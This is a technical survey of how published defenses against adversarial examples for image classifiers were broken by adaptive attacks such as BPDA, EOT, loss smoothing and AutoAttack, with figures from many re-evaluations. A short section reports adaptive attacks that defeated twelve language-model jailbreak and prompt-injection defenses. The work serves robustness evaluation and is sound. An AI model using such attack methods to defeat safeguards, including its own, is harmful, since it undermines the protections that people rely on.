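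A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, although this comparison is not quite fair. Both iterative attacks searched for the smallest l2 change that worked, so their images ended up just across the decision boundary, where a slightly different resizing can push them back. A better clue is that the network's accuracy was 0.6% under the 21 patterns used in the Carlini and Wagner attack but 62.9% under new ones, which shows that the attack had overfitted to those 21 patterns.

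Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which draws new patterns as the attack proceeds and so needs only a sample of the 12,528 patterns. Accuracy fell to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 used for the 32.8% figure. The classifier also gave every image the wrong label that the attackers had chosen for it. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten runs out of ten. If the classifier had still been right under a tenth of the patterns, an attack would have met that standard only about 35% of the time, so the altered images must have fooled it under nearly every pattern.

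This result is for an ordinary Inception-v3. Xie and colleagues' best system added the same random steps to an adversarially trained network and kept 86.1% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack with 21 patterns. A version of that system came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defense competition. Athalye and colleagues give no figure for the random steps combined with adversarial training.

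### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is by predicting each color value from the ones before it. The network assigned far lower probabilities to adversarial examples than to ordinary photographs. So PixelDefend uses it to clean an image before classification, replacing each color value in turn with the most probable value no more than 16 away on the 0-to-255 scale. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% when the classifier was an ordinary residual network and 70% when it was a network trained on FGSM examples.

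Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by writing out the cleaning procedure as one very deep differentiable network and running an iterative attack through it. The gradients vanished, and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. The attempt took about ten hours for 100 images. They also argued that because the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, a change that makes an image more probable is unlikely to fool the classifier. They concluded that such adversarial examples are hard to find in general, but they promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

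The vanishing gradients and the ten-hour running time were problems with Song and colleagues' attack, and BPDA avoids both. Athalye and colleagues ran the real cleaning procedure forward but skipped it when computing gradients. Song and colleagues had reported cleaning 3.6 images per second. At that speed, 100 steps would take about half a minute per image, compared with six minutes in the failed attack. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9% on a classifier that scores 95% on clean images. Training the two networks separately had therefore offered little protection.

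Athalye and colleagues used a model closely related to the original PixelCNN because a trained copy was available. They also put PixelDefend in front of a network trained with PGD and found that it did not make the network more robust.

### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, uses nearly the same idea. A generator G, trained on handwritten digits, turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, the defense runs gradient descent from several random starting points to find the z for which G(z) is closest to x. It then classifies G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only natural-looking digits, the attacker's changes should disappear.

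The designers reported 96% accuracy. They too had attacked the defense by differentiating through the whole search, and even with an unlimited budget they fooled their strongest model on fewer than 5% of images. An attack that fails even with an unlimited budget is another of the warning signs.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the idea behind the defense by reparameterization. They looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, minimizing

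‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

where L is now a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong, and c sets its weight. This worked for every image. The average l2 distance was 0.0027 per pixel, or a length of about 2.1 over the 784 pixels of a digit, compared with 1.45 for a classifier with no defense. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, and the classifier would get all of them wrong.

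Given an image that the generator had produced, the actual search often returned a slightly different one, which the classifier then labeled correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore had to use BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, leaving the 55% accuracy shown in the table. Even that required allowing changes with a length of about 4, nearly three times the average needed without a defense. The remaining robustness came from errors in the search, which acted like random noise, not from the principle the designers had proposed.

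An attacker can average over such noise. The July 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) added an attack that does this. It searched over z as before but averaged the loss over 100 small random shifts of the generated image, so that the classifier would probably be wrong wherever the defense's search ended up. Accuracy fell from 55% to 3% at the same budget, which made the 2018 study's one partial success nearly complete. Athalye and colleagues had run the defense with 20,000 search steps per image. Its designers recommended 200, and results vary more from run to run at that setting. With the recommended settings and several levels of noise, Jalal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 5%.

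### The two that held

Neither of the remaining defenses obfuscates gradients. Against the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the attacks left 47% accuracy, in line with the original figures. Athalye and colleagues note that the original evaluation had already checked for all five of their warning signs. They also caution that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training only on l-infinity attacks gives limited protection when the attacker's budget is measured with another distance. AutoAttack later lowered the 47% to 44%.

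Cascade adversarial training, by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, aims to provide the benefit of training on iterative attacks with less computation. The designers train one network and save the images that iterative attacks produce against it. They then train a second network on those images and on new one-step examples, with an extra loss term that keeps the logits for each clean image and its altered version close. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below the original result, because Na and colleagues had already tested the defense with a strong optimization attack. But the defense keeps only about 15% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. It is also weaker than thermometer encoding with adversarial training, which kept 30% at twice that budget.

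### How the designers replied

Athalye and colleagues discussed the work with researchers behind five of the defenses, and their paper includes two of the replies. One is from Ma and colleagues, whose detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID describes how the distances from an input to its nearest neighbors are spread, measured inside the network's layers. Ma and colleagues had found that LID is higher for adversarial examples than for normal images and trained the detector on the difference. They replied that they had never meant it as a defense, only as a way to study adversarial examples.

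That is a fair objection to counting LID among the broken defenses, and without LID the study broke five completely. However, Ma and colleagues had also argued that the detector is hard to evade. They had tried to fool the classifier and the detector together and never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the change. Their attack tried to move the image relative to its current nearest neighbors, but those neighbors change as the image moves, so the gradient was a poor guide. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

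The other reply concerns the input transformations of Guo, Rana and colleagues. They had proposed cropping, reducing the number of color levels, JPEG compression and two more elaborate methods: dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. They had not managed a successful white-box attack, and they credited much of this to randomness, since an attacker cannot know which random numbers the defense will draw.

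Secret random numbers stop an attacker who prepares for one particular draw. When Xie and colleagues optimized images against a single pattern, their classifier kept 97.4% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Athalye and colleagues' attacker didn't know the numbers either, but knowing how the defense draws them was enough to find changes that work for almost any draw. They used EOT for the random methods, BPDA for those without a useful derivative, and both for the two elaborate ones. They reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output the wrong class they had chosen every time.

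Guo and colleagues replied that the defense may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how the quilting works. Hiding the procedure is different from randomizing it, because an attacker can imitate random draws from a known distribution but cannot sample from a hidden procedure. Guo and colleagues may well be right, but they give up the white-box claim, and the study did not test the weaker claim. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

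The most consequential response came two years later and corrected the study itself. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off units in each layer of a trained network, keeping the most active ones most often. A layer draws r times from its units, each with a chance p proportional to its activity, so a unit survives with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

The network divides each surviving unit's value by q to keep overall activity the same. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step, a weak attack on a randomized network. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy with perturbations of up to 0.031.

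*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) showed that the attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) had succeeded against a weakened copy of the defense. Guneet Dhillon was the lead designer of SAP, and Nicholas Carlini had written the faulty re-implementation. SAP averages the network's output over many runs, but the copy ran the network only once. To restore accuracy on clean images, Carlini had also doubled r, the number of random draws that select which units in a layer to keep. The recommended value is the number of units in the layer. In a large layer whose units are all equally active, doubling r raises the share of units kept from about 63% to 86%, so the attack had much less randomness to overcome.

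The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, producing the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps. But adversarial images made on the same network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time, which was again a sign of masked gradients. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA, keeping the random pruning on the forward pass and leaving it out on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

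The original conclusion about SAP was therefore correct, but the evidence for it was flawed. The mistake was found only because both groups had released their code, and it shows that a re-implemented defense can look weaker than the original. Athalye and colleagues had also re-implemented other defenses, but for thermometer encoding and the input transformations they first reproduced the published accuracy, so the same error is less likely there.

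### The study and gradient penalties

Nine papers from one conference cannot show how often defenses fail in general. The study also does not rank the nine, because resisting attacks is much easier on MNIST than on ImageNet. It is still strong evidence about defenses that take away the attacker's gradient. Each of the seven did this through its construction: a discrete code, a transformation of the image, a search for neighbors, random pruning or a long optimization. None of the nine defenses involved training a network with a penalty on the input gradient.

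Researchers nevertheless came to distrust such penalties because of the result. Finlay and Oberman, who introduced their own gradient penalty in 2019, wrote that the idea that "gradients should be small" had motivated several defenses that later turned out to obfuscate gradients, citing Athalye and colleagues. As a result, they said, researchers now treated methods based on small gradients "with a healthy dose of skepticism". Finlay and Oberman did not survey anyone, but they had little reason to invent an obstacle to their own method.

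Their description of the study shows how the two ideas became mixed. They define gradient obfuscation as hiding or minimizing gradients, which is broader than Athalye and colleagues' definition. In PixelDefend the gradient did become tiny, but only when the designers differentiated through the long cleaning procedure. The classifier that followed this procedure was an ordinary network with ordinary gradients, which BPDA used.

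Other work provided better evidence for the skepticism. Defensive distillation had made loss gradients vanish without making networks robust. Song and colleagues included a similar method, label smoothing, as a baseline in their PixelDefend experiments. It trains a network to give every wrong class a small share of the probability, which they say makes the loss gradient very small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smoothed network kept 54% accuracy under FGSM but 8% under an iterative attack and 2% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. The network had a small gradient but almost no robustness, though neither method penalizes the gradient directly.

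Finlay and Oberman argued that anyone proposing a small-gradient method should test it with gradient-free attacks and give a bound on its robustness, and they did both for their own networks. Those requirements are reasonable after 2018, but the 41% robust accuracy of their best network at 8/255 suggests that a gradient penalty can meet them.

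## Later attacks tailored to particular defenses

Adaptive attacks had defeated one class of defenses before the ICLR 2018 study. By 2017, several groups were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers published the previous year. Each detector relied on a property that seemed to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten by choosing a suitable loss function for each, and concluded that the supposed differences are not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

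Almost no researchers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defense, in 2017. About a third of new defense papers included such tests in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the better-tested defenses were robust.

### Thirteen defenses, 2018 to 2020

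They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the result for every one. None of the thirteen penalizes the input gradient. The attacks substantially weakened all of them. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply. The table gives results for four of the defenses on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity budgets.

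| Defense | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The ensemble diversity defense trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, so that one change is less likely to fool them all. Nothing in the defense would be expected to mask gradients. Its original evaluation included many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD limited to ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image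 and moves back toward the original succeeded on the remaining images.

The error-correcting defense trains each of several networks on a different yes-or-no question about the class, then picks the class whose answers best match theirs. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image gray. They took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen to zero. The code contained a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations from the attack and used a loss on the raw scores, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

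Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the network's outputs. Under an attack tailored to this defense, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same adversarially trained network achieves without blending. The attack therefore removed nearly all the robustness that blending had appeared to add.

None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique, and all were simpler than the adaptive attacks the designers had tried. Most of the work went into finding a loss function that is easy to optimize and that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. The choice of loss mattered for a detector by Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits shift, on the assumption that adversarial examples tolerate noise less well than ordinary images. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks that used PGD with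 EOT. EOT made the altered images resistant to noise, but PGD also made the classifier abnormally confident, and the detector is sensitive to that too.

Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and changed the input until its logits matched, by minimizing

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z denotes the logits. The detector caught 17% of the resulting images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they also averaged this loss over the noise, it caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time. Roth and colleagues had used the right tool from 2018 with the wrong objective.

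### An activation function designed to break gradients

The k-winners-take-all defense, published in 2020, was designed to mask gradients. It replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a whole layer and sets the others to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer keeps a tenth of its values.

Suppose a layer of 100 units keeps its ten largest values and sets the rest to 0, and the tenth- and eleventh-largest values are 2.00 and 1.99. A tiny change to the image can reverse their order, so that one unit drops from about 2 to 0 and the other jumps from 0 to about 2. The gradient at the original image describes only the units that are switched on there, so it doesn't reflect the jump. With thousands of units in many layers, such switches happen constantly. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's output along a random direction, it stayed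 roughly level over tiny distances and then jumped, even though the largest change they plotted was only 0.1% of the input range.

The designers had tested their defense using PGD with 20 to 40 steps. They also transferred adversarial images from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and found that the loss fluctuated wildly and that the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

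They therefore looked for the slope of the loss over a wider region. If δ is a random change whose entries have standard deviation σ, the slope of the loss averaged over such changes is

E[ ( L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ) · δ ] / (2σ²)

SPSA relies on the same principle, but here σ was 8/255, as large as the whole budget. The two points in each pair therefore usually lay on opposite sides of many jumps, which averaging smooths into a general trend. The paper's printed formula averages gradients, but its text proposes averaging differences in the loss, and only differences reflect the jumps. With 20,000 random changes per step and 100 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

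Adversarial training without this activation function gives far higher accuracy under attack than 0.16%. Thermometer encoding had also weakened adversarial training, probably for the same reason.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that seemed different from earlier ones. "Ensemble everything everywhere" reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. The evidence included results from AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, and a visual test. When an attack started from a blank image and aimed for the class "cat" with no limit on changes, it produced a picture with cat-like features. This suggested that attackers could follow the gradients and that the network relied on features people recognize, as adversarially trained networks often do.

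The defense makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and gives them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class. A rule called CrossMax then combines their scores:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that the class now has in any layer.
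3. For each class, return the third-highest remaining score.

The rule is meant to stop one fooled layer from deciding the result.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, began by plotting the loss around an image in two directions, one of which led to an adversarial example. The surface was covered in spikes, with many local minima where a gradient-based attack could get stuck. When they fixed the random numbers, the surface became much smoother, so the randomness caused most of the spikes. Averaging over many random draws also revealed an overall slope that an attack could follow, though small spikes remained.

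In a second check, Zhang and colleagues tested the original attack on a network whose last layer they had retrained so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found an adversarial example in only 60% of cases, so its failures against the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

They then trained the defense using its public code and built up their own attack in stages. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

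| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax while computing the attack caused the largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. CrossMax probably masks gradients for much the same reason as k-winners-take-all: each class's final score depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can change which ones. Using the more successful of this attack and a second one on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

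In the first version of the attackers' report, each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Fort found the error, and in the corrected version a separate script checks the saved images against the original photographs. The corrected attack still leaves little of the claimed robustness, but it does not cover every version of the defense. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger, longer-trained models that produced the 72% figure, or the models that combined the defense with adversarial training.

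As with JARN, image-like gradients turned out to be a poor sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues write that defenses supported only by experiments all end up broken, with the notable exception of adversarial training.

### Diffusion purification and faulty gradients

Diffusion purification uses the same idea as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, but with a better image generator. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The defense adds enough noise to an image to drown out an attacker's changes, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and classifies the result.

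Diffusion-based purification is difficult to test because the gradient has to pass back through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. The DiffPure paper, which introduced a leading version of this defense, used an approximation called the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned this method because its accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and proposed a different approximation. *ADBM* (2024) reports that the new approximation also failed to provide the full gradient. Other researchers used checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. In principle, this gives the exact gradient.

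In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random draws, or left out part of the gradient when the defense used the original image to guide the denoising.

Evaluators usually purified each adversarial image once and recorded the result, which also favored the defense. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that an attacker can often submit the same image again. If an image fools the system 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. They therefore counted a defense as robust on an image only if it survived every attempt.

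Kassis and colleagues used this measure and also tried a stronger version of the defense, which purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote. The table gives robust accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 for DiffPure and GDMP, a guided version.

| Attack | DiffPure, all ten correct | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, all ten correct | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
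| DiffHammer, original code | 22.7% | not reported | 27.5% | not reported |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

Correcting the gradients more than halved robust accuracy under the DiffHammer attack. BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was much weaker than an attack with the true gradient. Kassis and colleagues explain that the denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it toward images that the classifier gets wrong. BPDA, by contrast, skips the denoiser on the backward pass.

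The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but their attack had no meaningful gradient, because differentiating through the guidance requires second derivatives that the software does not compute by default. When the attack included these derivatives, accuracy fell to 25.8% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.7% when all 128 had to be classified correctly.

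DiffPure with majority voting still kept 39.5% accuracy, not far below the 44% that the original adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% even with voting, but their attack has no 8/255 limit. It makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels and limits them with a learned measure of visual similarity. The result shows that DiffPure is vulnerable to hard-to-see changes, but it doesn't lower the 39.5% figure for attacks within the 8/255 limit.

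### Realistic compression

The strongest recent counterexample may be a defense that compresses and decompresses each image with a neural network before classifying it. Some of these networks are designed only to keep the image close to the original. Others are also designed to make it look realistic, so they fill in plausible details that compression removed, such as the texture of leaves. *Keep It Real*, by Räber and colleagues, reports that realistic compression is much harder to attack and that masked gradients do not explain the difference.

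They ran ordinary PGD through the whole system, as well as several adaptive attacks, including BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compression. One compression model without the realism goal clearly masked gradients. A classifier behind it kept 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 8/255 but 0.02% under BPDA. For CRDR, a model with adjustable realism, PGD with the true gradient was among the most effective attacks. Under the strongest attack on each setting, accuracy was 8.6% with low realism and 21.2% with high realism.

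Those figures come from attacks with only ten steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps against the high-realism setting, whose clean accuracy is 62.0%.

| PGD steps | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Realism still helps after 400 attack steps, since the low-realism setting keeps only 7.7% accuracy at 4/255 and 1.5% at 8/255. But most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 disappears under a longer attack. In both settings, the loss surface around the compressed images was also about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's. Räber and colleagues considered EOT unnecessary because the compression is deterministic. But k-winners-take-all is also deterministic, and smoothing the loss over nearby points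 broke it, so a similar attack might lower these figures further.

The researchers had proposed compression as a defense earlier in 2025, so these adaptive tests are not independent. They also put high-realism compression in front of eleven already robust classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Defenses against attackers who can only send queries

Other recent defenses assume a weaker, black-box attacker, who uses the class scores returned by an online service to estimate which changes to an input will help fool the network. These defenses alter the reported scores to mislead the attacker but leave the top class unchanged, so every adversarial example that fools the original network also fools the defended one.

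A 2022 defense called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the reported margin, the gap between a classifier's top two scores. The true margin shrinks as an image approaches the decision boundary, but AAA makes the reported margin grow over certain ranges, so an attacker who tries to shrink the reported margin there moves the image away from the boundary. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) got around this by trying to shrink the reported margin and, when progress stopped, trying to increase it instead. This reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier, protected by the version of AAA meant to resist adaptive attacks, from 61.7% to 41.5%.

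Fu and colleagues then proposed a replacement that breaks the relationship between true and reported margins into many short pieces. For a true margin m between 0 and 6, their standard settings report one of two values:

- high: 1.8 + 0.7m
- low: 1.8 − 0.3m

The defense alternates between returning a high and a low value across narrow bands of the true margin, m. Suppose the current image has a true margin of 4 and the defense returns the low value, 0.6. If the attacker finds a better image with a true margin of 3, the defense returns either 3.9 or 0.9. Both look worse than 0.6, so the attacker discards the better image.

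Fu and colleagues tested this defense against Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. With 2,500 queries per image and an l-infinity budget of 0.05, the standard attack reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 3.1% without the defense and 76.4% with it. The most successful of three adaptive tactics, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end, reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 66.3%. But that tactic is weak in general, since it left accuracy at 61.5% even without the defense, so the 66.3% result is weak evidence of how the defense would fare against a good adaptive attack.

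The formulas also suggest a stronger attack that Fu and colleagues did not test. In this range, the high value is always at least 1.8 and the low value at most 1.8, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which formula produced a reported margin and solve it for the true margin. For example, a reported margin of 0.6 must be a low value, so the true margin is m = (1.8 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 4. The same calculation works in every other range and would give the attacker the undefended margin.

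*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that distorts the attacker's estimate more directly. For each query, the defense computes the true gradient of the margin, then looks for scores close to the real ones whose implied gradient points as far as possible in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image and an l-infinity budget of 0.05, the defense reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%.

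Javeri and colleagues also ran their own adaptive tests on a transformer trained on ImageNet. EOT succeeded on 24.0% of images, and an attack that looks for patterns in the defense succeeded on 30.1%. Both rates were lower than the 33.8% that the standard Square Attack achieved against the same model and defense under the l-infinity budget. EOT was unlikely to help because the defense has no randomness to average out, and repeating queries uses up the query limit. These tests therefore do not show how the defense performs against an attack designed to undo its distortion.

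The protection depends on the attacker having only the scores and a limited number of queries. Anyone who obtains the weights can ignore the altered scores and run PGD on the original network. Attacks that use only the predicted label are also unaffected, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for their own defense. For example, Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack would receive the same labels as before. Label-only attacks usually need more queries than score-based ones, however, so the defenses may still make an attack harder.

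### Language-model defenses

Weak testing has also made defenses for language models look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads. Their adaptive attacks broke all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

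## Automated tests: standard attack suites and attacks written by AI

Researchers who propose a defense usually also choose the attacks used to test it. They pick the loss, the step size and the number of steps, and they have little reason to look for a better attack once the defense appears to work. Adaptive attacks by outsiders avoid this conflict of interest, but each one takes expert work. Croce and Hein found that researchers could overstate robustness even when they tried to follow the testing guidelines available since 2019. They therefore built AutoAttack, which anyone can run on a new network without choosing any settings.

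### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it:

- APGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, runs for 100 steps.
- APGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), runs for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes, those with the highest scores on the original image.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as flat, moves toward it and repeats, again for nine wrong classes.
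- Square Attack, the gradient-free attack based on random patches, makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, so its loss tends to level off after a few steps and running it longer adds little. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, long enough to cross the permitted region, and shortens them when progress slows. A 100-step run has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size did not change at that checkpoint. After each halving, the attack resumes from the best point found so far.

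The DLR loss deals with networks whose scores are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as in defensive distillation. For an image x with correct label y, it is

DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 2. The loss is then −2/8, or −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/800, which is still −0.25, and the gradient with respect to the image does not change either. Under cross-entropy, the same multiplication lowers the second class's probability from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero. The formula needs at least three classes, so it cannot test a two-class network such as the ballot readers that Mahmood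 and colleagues attacked.

The loss function mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy. APGD lowered it to 54.0% with cross-entropy and to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

### Re-testing more than 50 networks

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks and six randomized ones, drawn from 35 papers. Thirteen of the deterministic networks lost more than ten percentage points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The randomized networks did worse, losing more than ten points in seven of nine tests.

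The largest fall in the main comparison was on MNIST, where a network by Taghanaki and colleagues went from 64% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, a network by Wang and Zhang fell by 40 points, and a randomized network by Grathwohl and colleagues fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. The table shows the results of the individual attacks on five of the deterministic networks, including one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues, who proposed k-winners-take-all. The budget was about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

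| Network | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
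| Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, so APGD with that loss barely lowered accuracy from its clean value of 81.3%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD work. On the network by Wang and Zhang, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy higher than the designers had claimed, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have accepted a figure 40 points too high. FAB had no effect on k-winners-take-all, but Square Attack did well because it does not need the misleading gradients. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on a network, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network.

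In one case, AutoAttack came provably close to the true robust accuracy. An MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers had proved that no attack within the budget can push its accuracy below 93.32%. Large networks seldom have proofs this tight. The re-test left out defenses whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model, so 13 in 49 is not a reliable estimate of how often papers overstate robustness.

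### RobustBench and the best current results

A fixed test allowed researchers to rank defenses on equal terms. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a set of public leaderboards based on AutoAttack. They accept a defense only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its output has no randomness and it runs no optimization loop when classifying an image. Defenses that don't meet these conditions, they argue, often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. Because designers can tune a defense against a fixed public test, Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks and aim to show the lowest accuracy measured so far for each defense.

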